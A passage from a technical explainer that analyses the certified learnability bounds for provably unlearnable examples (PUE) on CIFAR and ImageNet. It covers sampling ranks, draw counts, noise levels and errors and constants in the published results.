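| 0.5 | 0.9626 | 977 (99.3%) | 976 (98.8%) |
| 1 | 0.9887 | 997 (99.6%) | 996 (98.8%) |
| 1.25 | 0.9943 | 1,000 (99.7%) | 999 (97.7%) |
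| 1.5 | 0.9973 | abstain | 1,000 (93.3%) |

In the last row, even the largest score falls below the quantile 6.7% of the time, so the defender should abstain. The printed sum can't lead to abstention, because at $k=n$ it equals $1-(1-\bar q)^n$, which for 1,000 draws is indistinguishable from 1, so the largest score always passes. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report abstentions, so their program must have used a different rule from the printed one, possibly the correct one.

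The other error is in the loop that searches for the rank. The loop tries every rank from $n\bar q$, rounded up, to $n$, and each rank that passes overwrites the one stored before it. If one rank passes, all higher ranks do too, so the loop ends with $k=n$ and the algorithm as written returns the largest score at every radius. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues instead describe the answer as the smallest valid rank. Chiang and colleagues also look for the smallest valid rank, using a binary search.

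The loop error doesn't invalidate the guarantee as long as the largest score is a valid bound, but it loosens the bound by three ranks when $\eta=\sigma$ and by 78 when $\eta=0$. Together, the loop error and the faulty sum produce a bound even when there are too few draws to support one. A correct implementation stops the sum at $k-1$ and the loop at the first rank that passes.

To handle cases with too few draws, Chiang and colleagues add an artificial score of infinity to the end of the sorted list. If no actual score is high enough, the upper limit on the coordinate is infinite. The equivalent here would be to report a bound of 100%, since accuracy cannot exceed that. Every classifier satisfies this bound, so abstaining instead loses no information.

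### How many draws to take

With more draws, the reported score can be closer to the quantile it is meant to bound. When $\eta=\sigma$, 1.13% of noisy copies lie at or above the true quantile (ignoring ties), but only three of the 1,000 sampled scores, or 0.3%, lie above the reported one. With 10,000 draws the rank would be about 9,912, leaving 0.88% above it. The extra draws could lower the bound noticeably if the distribution of accuracies has a long upper tail, but they would change little if the accuracies are tightly clustered.

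Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) used ten thousand draws in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, for an earlier certificate that also adds noise to parameters. They wanted to prove that a thief could not easily remove a watermark from a stolen model. The owner trains the model to give chosen labels to a set of trigger images, for example images with text superimposed. An unrelated model is unlikely to give the same labels, so high accuracy on these images is evidence of theft. To check a suspect model, the owner adds noise to its parameters many times and takes the median accuracy on the trigger images. The certificate is a lower limit on this median after the thief has moved the parameters by up to a given distance.

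Bansal and colleagues had more draws and a quantile that is easier to estimate because it is less far into the tail. They start from the median, and a shift of one $\sigma$ takes them to the 0.159 quantile, with about 1,600 of their 10,000 draws below it. Wang and colleagues start from the 0.9 quantile, and the same relative shift takes them to the 0.9887 quantile, with only about 11 of their 1,000 draws above it. They could have chosen a lower $q$, but a guarantee that covers only half of the draws would be of little use to someone protecting data. The high guarantee level makes their quantile hard to estimate by sampling and limits the radius that a given number of draws can support.

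### When the defender does not have the test set

So far, the defender has measured the accuracy of each noisy copy exactly by running it on the whole test set, and the resulting bound applies to that test set. A defender who lacks the test set, or who cares about future images from the same source, has to measure accuracy on a sample of $N$ clean, labelled images. Each measured accuracy may then be too low by chance.

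Wang and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. For one fixed classifier, the true accuracy is at most the measured accuracy plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. With $N=5{,}000$ and $\beta=0.01$, the margin is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

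This is not enough for 1,000 noisy copies, because each one has its own chance of an unlucky measurement and the defender reports a score selected from among them. Wang and colleagues apply a union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. If each copy is allowed a failure probability of $\beta/n$, the total stays within $\beta$. The margin becomes

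$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.01$, $2n/\beta$ is 200,000 and its logarithm is about 12.2. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.035. All 1,000 true accuracies are then at most 3.5 points above the measured ones, so the same holds for the $k$-th score in the sorted list, and the defender adds 3.5 points to the certified bound. A measured bound of 12.1% would become 15.6%. This adjusted bound can fail if either the noisy copies or the images are an unlucky draw, so with $\alpha=0.01$ as well, the overall confidence is 98%.

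The formula that Wang and colleagues give with their experiments yields about 0.05 for the same numbers. The two margins differ by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, as they would if the 2 in front of $N$ were dropped. The larger margin is still valid, but it makes the bound more cautious than the inequality requires.

Even a margin of 3.5 points is large when chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% and a well-protected dataset keeps classifiers close to that. The margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and the defender would need about 61,000 images, slightly more than all of CIFAR-10, to reduce it to one point. The number of noisy copies matters much less because it appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 raises the margin from 3.5 to 3.8 points.

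Part of the margin arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for an accuracy of 50%, where measurements vary most. For a classifier that gets 10% of 5,000 images right, a binomial confidence limit with the same failure probability of $\beta/n$ would add only about 2 points. With either method, the defender must keep the sampled images and their altered versions out of the surrogate's training. Otherwise the surrogate depends on the images used to test it, and neither bound is guaranteed to hold.

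Wang and colleagues also look for a result that reflects properties of the surrogate, which Hoeffding's inequality ignores. They turn to PAC-Bayesian theory, which deals with the average performance of classifiers drawn at random from a distribution. Their corollary states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\mathbb E_\epsilon[A(\hat\theta+\epsilon)]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_\epsilon[\hat A(\hat\theta+\epsilon)]-\sqrt{\frac{\|\hat\theta\|^2/\sigma^2+\ln(N/\alpha)}{2(N-1)}},$$

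where $\hat A$ is accuracy on the sampled images. The subtracted term gets smaller as $\sigma$ grows. They infer that a surrogate whose accuracy holds up under heavy noise can support a bound that carries over better to new images.

The corollary supports this only weakly. It limits the average rather than a quantile, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and it gives a lower limit on accuracy when the defender needs an upper one. It is also likely to be uninformative in practice. With 10,000 sampled images, $\sigma=0.25$ and a measured average of 10%, the right-hand side drops below zero once the length of the parameter vector, $\|\hat\theta\|$, exceeds about 3.4. A ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters reaches that length if its weights are typically about 0.001 in size, and they are usually larger. A defender without the test set therefore still has to rely on the added margin.

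### What a run costs

One certification run by Wang and colleagues takes about one GPU-hour on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and 26.4 GPU-hours on the 100 ImageNet classes they use. On CIFAR, 1,000 noisy copies each classify 10,000 test images, which takes about 3.6 seconds per copy. The ImageNet run uses only 5,000 test images, but they are much larger, and each copy takes about 95 seconds. Running time grows in proportion to the number of draws, so using 10,000, as Bansal and colleagues did, would take about ten GPU-hours for CIFAR and 264 for ImageNet.

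The defender does this computation once per surrogate and noise level. By contrast, the object-detection system of Chiang and colleagues must run 2,000 noisy evaluations on every new image before it can give a certified answer.

The defender can also reuse one set of draws for many radii and guarantee levels, because changing $\eta$ or $q$ changes only the rank of the score to read from the sorted list. Changing $\sigma$ requires new draws. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing $q$ and $\eta$ by grid search, which takes little extra computation when the draws are reused. However, the 99% confidence applies to each setting separately. If the defender tries ten settings and then picks one by looking at the bounds, the confidence that all ten bounds are valid may be as low as 90%.

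Dividing $\alpha$ by ten restores the 99%. When $\eta=\sigma$, this only moves the rank from 997 to 998. When $\eta=1.25\sigma$, the largest of 1,000 scores fails 0.34% of the time, which is more than the 0.1% now allowed, so the defender has to abstain or take more draws.

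## Choosing the size of the set

A defender wants a large certified radius, a high guarantee level, a low bound and a short computation, but improving one usually makes another worse. The number of draws sets the firmest limit, because beyond a certain radius the procedure abstains regardless of the scores.

### The largest radius that $n$ draws can support

The highest bound the procedure can report is the largest of the $n$ scores. That score is a valid bound if at least one draw reaches the true $\bar q$ quantile. A single draw falls below the quantile with probability at most $\bar q$, so all $n$ do with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. The defender needs this to be no more than $\alpha$, which means $\bar q\le\alpha^{1/n}$. Substituting the formula for $\bar q$ from Theorem 1 and converting both sides to positions on the bell curve gives

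$$\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\ \le\ \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

The largest radius is therefore

$$\eta_{\max}=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\right).$$

With 1,000 draws and $\alpha=0.01$, $\alpha^{1/n}$ is 0.9954, which corresponds to 2.605 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. A guarantee level of 0.9 corresponds to 1.282 standard deviations, and subtracting this gives a radius of about $1.32\sigma$.

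The same reasoning is standard in safety analysis, where engineers run a simulation many times and take the worst result as a limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) gives the probability that the largest of $N$ results exceeds the $\gamma$ quantile as $1-\gamma^N$. At least 59 runs are needed for the largest result to exceed the 95% quantile with a probability of at least 95%.

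In a simulation in the same work, the largest value in one sample of 59 was about 45, and 234 of 1,000 further samples had a larger maximum. Before either of two samples is drawn, each is equally likely to have the higher maximum, so a defender who certifies at the edge of the supported radius and then repeats the run has about an even chance of getting a higher bound the second time.

### Checking the formula against published abstentions

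Wang and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 surrogates at 23 radii between 0.001 and 1.00, with smoothing noise from 0.1 to 1.0. From 0.05 upwards, the radii are 0.05 apart. The largest radius with a result should be the last one below $\eta_{\max}$, and it is:

| Smoothing noise $\sigma$ | $\eta_{\max}$ from the formula | Largest radius certified | Next radius, where the procedure abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
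| 0.1 | 0.132 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.265 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.397 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.529 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.662 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.794 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.926 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At $\sigma=0.8$ and above, the formula allows radii beyond 1.00, and there are no abstentions. The cut-offs are the same for all four surrogates and for CIFAR-100, as expected from the formula, which includes neither the scores nor the dataset. An abstention is therefore not evidence of how well or badly the alteration protects the data.

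The same results help to show which rule the program used, given the two errors in the printed algorithm. At $\sigma=0.5$, the correct rule gives the largest score at radii 0.60 and 0.65, so the two bounds should be equal, and they are for all four surrogates (13.11, 13.72, 14.54 and 14.00%). At $\sigma=0.8$, the correct rule gives the second-highest score at 0.90 and 0.95 and the highest at 1.00. The published bounds for all four surrogates are equal at the first two radii and higher at the third. The printed loop would have returned the largest score at every radius. The program almost certainly searched for the smallest valid rank, so the errors seem to be only in the printed version.

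These repeated values arise because ranks are whole numbers. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces this use of sorted samples to Wilks in 1941 and notes that it is conservative for the same reason, in that the true confidence often exceeds the one requested. For example, when $\eta=1.2\sigma$, the second-highest of 1,000 scores has 98.9% confidence, just short of 99%, so the defender must report the highest score, which has 99.9%. The gap between these two scores can be large. For one surrogate at $\sigma=0.8$, the second-highest score is 13.72% and the highest is 15.17%.

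### What a larger radius costs in draws

A defender who needs more than $1.32\sigma$ can keep $\sigma$ fixed and take more draws. Solving $\bar q^{\,n}\le\alpha$ for $n$ gives the minimum number,

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln\bar q}.$$

The table applies this with $q=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.01$. The GPU-hours are extrapolations from the running times that Wang and colleagues report, not measurements.

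| $\eta/\sigma$ | Noisy copies above the $\bar q$ quantile | Minimum draws | GPU-hours, CIFAR-10 | GPU-hours, 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 89 | 407 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,900 | 9,000 | 9 | 240 |
| 3 | 1 in 108,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 13,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 million | 70 million | 70,000 | 1.9 million |

Most laboratories have enough compute for a ratio of 2, and some have enough for a ratio of 3. A ratio of 4 would take one GPU about eight years, even on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. The computing time grows this steeply because the defender has to draw at least one classifier from beyond the quantile, and the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. Each tenfold increase in draws therefore adds less to the radius than the one before. 10,000 draws support a radius of $2.03\sigma$, 100,000 support $2.63\sigma$ and a million support $3.15\sigma$.

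Lowering the confidence level increases the radius only slightly. With 1,000 draws, going from 99% to 95% confidence increases the radius from $1.32\sigma$ to $1.47\sigma$ but raises the allowed chance of an invalid bound from 1% to 5%.

Randomised smoothing of images has the same limit. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) estimates that certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence takes roughly 100,000 samples. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows the effect in an example with a flat boundary between two classes. The true radius equals the distance to the boundary, but with $\sigma=1$ and 100,000 samples, the certified radius stops growing once that distance reaches about 4. The image certificate reaches a larger radius with the same number of samples because the winning label only has to keep more than half of the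 vote. Half corresponds to position 0 on the bell curve, so nothing is subtracted from the radius, whereas a guarantee level of 0.9 subtracts $1.28\sigma$ and leaves only about $2.5\sigma$ for 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence.

### Exchanging radius for guarantee level

The guarantee level $q$ and the radius $\eta$ enter the procedure only through the sum $\Phi^{-1}(q)+\eta/\sigma$. Any two settings with the same sum, noise and draws have the same rank and certified bound. Raising $q$ from 0.9 to 0.95 increases $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ from 1.28 to 1.64, so the defender can keep the bound unchanged by reducing the radius by $0.36\sigma$.

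One measured score therefore supports many guarantees. With $\sigma=0.25$, one of Wang and colleagues' surrogates has a bound of 14.67% at a radius of 0.25 with $q=0.9$. The same bound holds at a radius of 0.57 with $q=0.5$, 0.16 with $q=0.95$, and 0.06 with $q=0.98$. All these guarantees hold together if the reported score is at least the true $\bar q$ quantile, so the defender can quote them all without dividing $\alpha$ among them.

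The same sum explains how the largest radius depends on $q$. With 1,000 draws and $\sigma=0.25$, the formula gives:

| Guarantee level $q$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 |

Above $q=0.9954$ there is no radius left, and even the noisy copies of the unshifted surrogate have no valid bound.

Wang and colleagues tested nine guarantee levels $q$ from 0.1 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all with $\sigma=0.25$. On all three datasets, a higher $q$ reduced the largest radius they could certify and usually raised the bound at a given radius. The curves for different $q$ lie close together at small radii, where even the 0.9 quantile falls among the tightly clustered scores. They separate as the radius grows, because a high $q$ then requires one of the few best scores, which are more spread out.

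They chose $q=0.9$ as a compromise between a sound probability and a reasonable radius. The long radii at the top of the table come with guarantees too weak for almost any defender.

### How the bound rises with the radius

Within the supported range, a larger radius gives a higher bound, since it moves the reported score up the sorted list. These are Wang and colleagues' bounds for a single CIFAR-10 surrogate, with $q=0.9$ and a dash where the procedure abstained:

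| $\sigma$ | $\eta=0.001$ | $\eta=0.10$ | $\eta=0.20$ | $\eta=0.30$ | $\eta=0.50$ | $\eta=0.65$ | $\eta=1.00$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.62% | 11.86% | 13.20% | 15.75% | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 10.40% | 10.73% | 11.17% | 11.60% | 12.73% | 14.00% | – |
| 0.8 | 10.53% | 10.68% | 10.86% | 11.18% | 11.52% | 12.12% | 15.17% |
| 1.0 | 10.50% | 10.66% | 10.78% | 10.96% | 11.51% | 11.71% | 13.18% |

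All the bounds are fairly close to the 10% that guessing would score. In the first row, the bound rises by about five points before the procedure abstains, and half of that rise comes between 0.20 and 0.30. The last entry in each of the first three rows is the largest of 1,000 scores, so these entries are the least stable.

Comparisons down a column are more likely to mislead. At a radius of 0.30, raising the noise from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers the bound from 15.75% to 10.96% and quadruples the largest supported radius. The defender seems to get a larger set and a stronger guarantee with no extra computation.

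### Why heavier noise flatters the certificate

The protected data and the surrogate are the same in every row of that table. Heavier noise lowers the bound partly because a given radius is then a smaller multiple of $\sigma$, which allows a lower rank. It also damages the noisy copies. A network with too much noise in its weights does little better than guess, so its score approaches 10% whether or not the original network was a good classifier.

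Comparing bounds at the same rank separates the two effects. When $\eta=\sigma$, the procedure always reports the fourth-highest of 1,000 scores. For the surrogate in the table, this score is 14.67% at $\sigma=0.25$ and 12.73% at $\sigma=0.5$. Because the rank is the same, the difference comes from the copies, apart from sampling error. The drop is larger for another surrogate, which Wang and colleagues trained with less noise on its weights. At a radius of only 0.001, its bound falls from 14.57% with $\sigma=0.1$ to 10.41% with $\sigma=0.2$, which is barely above chance.

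A hypothetical classifier with one parameter shows how large this effect can be. Suppose its accuracy is 50% for parameters between −1 and 1 and 10% everywhere else, with the surrogate at 0. With $\sigma=0.5$, about 95% of the draws land in the accurate region, and the certified bound is 50% at any radius. With $\sigma=10$, only 8% of the draws land there. At a radius of 1, the required quantile is then 0.916, and since 92% of draws have 10% accuracy, the bound is 10%, even though the parameters between −1 and 1, including the surrogate, still give 50% accuracy.

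The same thing would happen with unprotected data. The accuracy of a classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images falls to chance if the noise on its weights is heavy enough, and the procedure would then certify a bound near 10%. The low bound would not be evidence about the data, as with a surrogate with random weights.

In other uses of randomised smoothing, heavy noise makes the result visibly worse, so the person choosing $\sigma$ has a reason to limit it. Cohen and colleagues listed the best noise level for each certified radius on ImageNet. For a radius of 0.5, the best $\sigma$ was 0.25, and the smoothed classifier was provably correct on 49% of images. For a radius of 3.0, the best $\sigma$ was 1.00, and the classifier was provably correct on 12%. Between these two noise levels, accuracy without an attack fell from 67% to 44%. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) varied the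 noise from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10. The average certified radius of correctly classified images rose steadily from 0.34 to 1.80. The average over all images rose to about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32, because more images were misclassified and counted as having a radius of zero.

The same conflict arises in defences against poisoned training data. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add noise to the training images to mask an attacker's changes. Larger changes require more noise, and too much noise makes the images impossible to classify. They conclude that in that case the defender should rely on random subsets of the training data instead of adding noise to the images.

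In all three cases, people want an accurate classifier, and noise that ruins its accuracy also spoils their certificate. A defender who publishes unlearnable examples wants classifiers to be inaccurate, so damage caused by the noise looks like success.

Wang and colleagues take the lower bounds at high $\sigma$ and small radii not as success but as a sign that noise has widened the gap between the certified bound and True Learnability, the best accuracy that any classifier trained on the data could reach. They highlight the highest bound at each radius in their results, and their slides list "certify higher learnability" as a way to make the certificate tighter. For a single protected dataset, then, a higher bound is more informative. But when the defender compares two alterations using the same architecture, noise, radius, guarantee level and method of training the surrogate, the lower bound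 is evidence of better protection.

Certificates with different $\sigma$ allow neither comparison, because they describe different sets. For a ResNet-18, draws with $\sigma=0.25$ lie in a thin shell about 829 units from the surrogate, and draws with $\sigma=0.8$ lie in one about 2,650 units away, so a draw from one shell almost never lands in the other. A certificate with $\sigma=0.8$ and $\eta=1.0$ therefore does not extend one with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\eta=0.3$, even though both numbers are larger. The sets nest only when the certificates use the same $\sigma$, in which case each set contains those with a smaller radius.

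### How much of the trade-off can be avoided

Wang and colleagues conclude that confident certificates are possible only at small $\eta$, and that "thoroughly breaking this trade-off seems impossible". The formula for $\eta_{\max}$ supports this conclusion for any realistic computing budget. The bound also keeps rising as the radius grows, however many draws are taken.

They find better noise and better surrogates more promising. If the surrogate stays accurate under heavier noise, the defender can raise $\sigma$ and get a larger radius without reducing the copies to guessing. They also suspect that some layers of a network tolerate noise better than others, and suggest giving each layer its own noise level. Theorem 1 would carry over with little change, because dividing the shift in each layer by that layer's standard deviation reduces the problem to equal noise. The allowed shifts would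 then form an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions where the noise is heavier. They also think a Gaussian may be the wrong distribution, because the ideal noise would have a high probability of producing the most accurate classifiers. Any other distribution would need its own version of the half-space argument.

### A way to choose the settings

The defender should first choose the two settings that describe the guarantee, before looking at any scores. The guarantee level $q$ depends on how often a classifier from the set may exceed the bound, and the radius $\eta$ depends on how far the threat could plausibly move the centre. Wang and colleagues, for instance, stopped at $\eta=1.0$ because fine-tuning with clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy within that distance.

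The defender next chooses the noise level. The bound is a poor guide to this choice, so it is better to test the level using a second classifier with the same architecture, trained in the same way on the original images. The defender adds noise to both classifiers and compares the accuracy of the noisy copies. If the copies of the clean-trained classifier are clearly more accurate, the defender can use that noise level to distinguish protected data from unprotected data. If both sets of copies are about 10% accurate, the defender needs less noise or a surrogate that tolerates it better.

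Once $\sigma$ is fixed, the formula gives the minimum number of draws. Taking about twice as many is sensible because, with 2.2 times the minimum, the defender can report the fourth-highest score instead of the highest, which makes the result vary less between runs.

Suppose the defender wants a radius of 0.5 at $q=0.9$ for the surrogate in the last table. With 1,000 draws, Wang and colleagues' bounds at that radius are 14.21% for $\sigma=0.4$, 12.73% for $\sigma=0.5$ and 11.51% for $\sigma=1.0$. The lowest bound is the most attractive to publish, but it is also the most likely to reflect damage from the noise. If the comparison with the clean-trained classifier rules out everything above $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is twice $\sigma$, and the defender needs at least 9,000 draws, or about 19,500 (roughly 20 GPU-hours) for the steadier result. With only 1,000 draws, the defender can still certify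 the radius of 0.5 by lowering $q$ to 0.7, but up to 30% of the classifiers drawn from the set may then exceed the bound.

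## Preparing the surrogate classifier and the protected data

The settings determine which quantile the defender reports, but the scores depend on the surrogate and the protected data. Wang and colleagues try to improve both. A good surrogate raises the bound because some of its noisy copies are accurate classifiers, while good protected data lowers the bound by making such copies rare.

A low bound can therefore mean strong protection or a surrogate so fragile that noise breaks every copy. For CIFAR-10 images protected with EMN, at a smoothing noise of 0.8, Wang and colleagues list bounds that rise from 5.86% to 9.02% as the radius grows, all below the 10% that guessing scores. The bounds for PUE-10, a version of their own alteration, are higher, at 10.10% for a radius of 0.1 and 13.72% for a radius of 1.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower EMN bounds to the EMN surrogate, whose ordinary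 training did not prepare it for noise on its weights, rather than to better protection. Most of the gap, however, comes from a constant that they subtracted from the EMN bounds.

### Training under random parameter noise

PUE keeps EMN's alternation between training the surrogate and adjusting the alteration, but adds noise to the weights in both parts:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma'$ to the surrogate's weights, compute the loss of this noisy copy on the altered images, and use the result to update the original weights. Do this for 10 training steps on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 or 100 on ImageNet.
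2. Hold the weights still, add fresh noise to them, and adjust the alteration to lower the loss of the noisy copies. Keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value, or 16/255 on ImageNet.
3. Alternate the two parts while raising $\sigma'$ in stages, and stop when the surrogate's validation error falls below 10%.

With $\xi$ for the pixel limit, the problem at each noise level is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\xi}\ \mathbb E_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma'^2 I)}\ \mathcal L\big(f_{\theta+\epsilon}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

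The first part improves the surrogate. Smoothing noise changes the weights a lot, and an ordinary network is not trained to work after such a large change. If a surrogate still fits the altered images under this noise, it is surrounded in weight space by classifiers that also fit them, and some of these may do well on clean images too.

The second part improves the data by fitting the alteration to many noisy copies of the network, which gives all of them an easy way to lower the loss. An alteration fitted to a single network may stop working as a shortcut when the weights change. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, describe another successor to EMN with a similar aim, stable error-minimising noise, which is meant to stay effective when the network's parameters or the images change. They single out PUE for its certified bounds.

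Preparation takes much more compute as the training noise increases. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues needed 0.24 GPU-hours to produce the protected data and the surrogate together at $\sigma'=0.05$, 1.20 at 0.15, 19.68 at 0.20 and 39.60 at 0.25. At 0.3 and above, training did not converge in the time they allowed. Preparation at 0.25, the highest workable level, therefore takes about 40 times as much compute as a certification run. In their slides, they list faster training among the improvements still needed.

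They compare three versions of the method. PUE-B, the baseline, uses noise only to train the surrogate. PUE-1 and PUE-10 also use noise to adjust the alteration, with one and ten random perturbations of the weights respectively.

This alternation produces an online surrogate, which develops alongside the protected data. An offline surrogate is a new network that the defender trains under noise once the data is finished. Wang and colleagues stop training it when its error on the altered images is below 10% and it has made at least one pass through the data with noise on its weights. With $\sigma'=0.25$, training takes about 2.16 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. An offline surrogate can test any protected dataset, however its owner made it. It also starts with only the finished data, as the attacker does.

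### The constant added to the published bounds

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues explain that they want to compare accuracy gains, meaning the certified bound minus the surrogate's own clean accuracy. To put these gains on a common scale, they add a constant to every bound. For an online surrogate $X$ with certified bound $b_X$, the listed figure is

$$b_X+A(\hat\theta_{\text{PUE-B}})-A(\hat\theta_X).$$

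The PUE-B surrogate scores 9.96% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The constant for EMN is −4.72 points, so the EMN surrogate must score 14.68%. Removing the constants gives the bounds that the sampling procedure actually produced at $\sigma=0.8$:

| Surrogate | Its own clean accuracy | Constant added | Listed bounds, small to large radius | Bounds without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 14.68% | −4.72 | 5.86% to 9.02% | 10.58% to 13.74% |
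| PUE-10 | 10.64% | −0.68 | 10.10% to 13.72% | 10.78% to 14.40% |

The EMN bounds are now slightly above chance, like those of every other surrogate under such heavy noise. A network that gives every image the same label scores exactly 10% on CIFAR-10, so nine out of ten noisy copies scoring below 6% would be very odd.

Subtracting a constant removes the guarantee. The theorem and the sampling argument support only the score at the chosen rank, so a defender who told users that the EMN bound was 5.86%, which is 4.72 points lower, would have no proof. Adding a constant does less harm, because a figure above a valid bound is still a valid bound. On ImageNet, for example, the constant is +0.15 for EMN, PUE-1 and PUE-10, which makes their listed bounds slightly looser than necessary.

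The gain is also a questionable measure of a surrogate, because it falls when the surrogate itself is more accurate. The EMN surrogate has 14.68% accuracy, which is higher than its certified bound at every listed radius, so its gain is always negative. Theorem 1 allows this because it limits the accuracy of classifiers drawn at random around the surrogate, not the accuracy of the surrogate itself. But the surrogate is also in the neighbourhood, so anyone looking there for the best classifier can get at least 14.68% accuracy, and a defender should report that figure next to the bound.

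### Comparing surrogates, then alterations

To test the training method, Wang and colleagues compare the PUE-B surrogate with the plain EMN surrogate. According to their slides, both certify the same set of unlearnable examples, so the surrogate with the higher bound is better. PUE-B is better, but the listed figures greatly overstate its advantage.

PUE-B's margin over EMN can be estimated from the experiments on noise levels. One surrogate there, trained at $\sigma'=0.25$, is probably PUE-B, because its bound under the lightest smoothing noise is 9.96%, the same as PUE-B's accuracy. At $\sigma=0.8$, its bounds are 10.68% for a radius of 0.1 and 15.17% for a radius of 1.0. If this surrogate is PUE-B, it leads EMN by about 5 to 6 points in the listed figures, but only by about 0.1 points at the small radius and 1.4 at the large one after removing the constant.

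To test the alteration, they train the surrogates in the same way and change only how the alteration is adjusted, so a lower bound is now better. The slides report lower bounds for PUE-10 than for PUE-B. In the listed figures, PUE-10 is 0.58 points lower at a radius of 0.1 and 1.45 points lower at 1.0, again assuming that the surrogate from the noise experiments is PUE-B. Without the constant, PUE-10 is 0.10 points higher at a radius of 0.1 and 0.77 points lower at 1.0.

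The second difference is hard to interpret, because at a radius of 1.0 each bound is the highest of 1,000 scores. Surrogates trained at noise levels of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 have bounds of 13.74, 13.23 and 15.17% at this radius, a spread of almost two points. There is therefore little evidence at this smoothing noise that PUE-10 leaves fewer accurate neighbours than PUE-B. Repeating the certification with new draws and newly trained surrogates would test this better.

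The offline comparison is fairer to other kinds of protection. Wang and colleagues train a new surrogate under the same noise on each of the datasets protected with PUE-10, EMN and one-pixel shortcuts (which change one pixel per image). The earlier version of their paper, *Provably Unlearnable Examples* (2024), presents PUE as having lower certified bounds than existing protections.

The constants also affect this comparison. On CIFAR-10, the PUE-10 surrogate scores 10.32% and serves as the reference. The constant for EMN is +0.94 points, so wherever PUE-10's listed figure is lower than EMN's by less than that, EMN has the lower bound once the constant is removed. The constant for one-pixel shortcuts is −0.28, so removing it helps PUE-10. On CIFAR-100, the constant for EMN is only +0.01, so the listed comparison needs no correction. Wang and colleagues did not certify one-pixel shortcuts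 on CIFAR-100, or any offline surrogate on ImageNet.

A comparison of architectures changes even more. Wang and colleagues made the protected images with a ResNet-18, then trained offline ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 surrogates on them and certified both at $\sigma=0.25$. They subtracted 2.26 points from the ResNet-50 bounds:

| Radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50, as listed | ResNet-50 without the constant |
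|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.57% | 7.86% | 10.12% |
| 0.10 | 11.10% | 8.15% | 10.41% |
| 0.20 | 11.68% | 8.91% | 11.17% |
| 0.25 | 12.22% | 9.95% | 12.21% |
| 0.30 | 13.20% | 10.97% | 13.23% |

They conclude that the certifying surrogate should have the same architecture as the one used to make the alteration, and that a ResNet-50 is worse at finding accurate classifiers through random noise. The bounds differ by about half a point at small radii and are practically equal at 0.25 and 0.30, which is weak support for a rule about matching architectures.

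### Matching training noise to smoothing noise

The training noise $\sigma'$ and the smoothing noise $\sigma$ are separate choices. Wang and colleagues certified surrogates with different training noise at many smoothing levels. The bounds were generally highest when $\sigma'$ equaled $\sigma$. The table gives some of their bounds at a radius of 0.001. At this radius the rank of the reported score is almost the same for every $\sigma$, so the differences between bounds come from the noisy copies. A dash marks a combination they did not list.

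| Dataset and training noise | $\sigma=0.10$ | $\sigma=0.20$ | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.20 | 10.58% | 11.70% | – | 10.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 9.96% | 10.02% | 10.62% | 10.35% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.10 | 1.81% | 1.17% | – | 1.13% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.20 | 1.24% | 1.51% | – | 1.14% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.25 | 1.12% | 1.27% | 1.32% | 1.18% |

In each row, the bound is highest when the noise matches the level used in training. A plausible reason is that lighter noise produces copies that behave much like the surrogate, which performs close to chance, while heavier noise stops them from working. Noise at the training level changes the copies a good deal but leaves them working, so their scores spread out and the best ones are higher.

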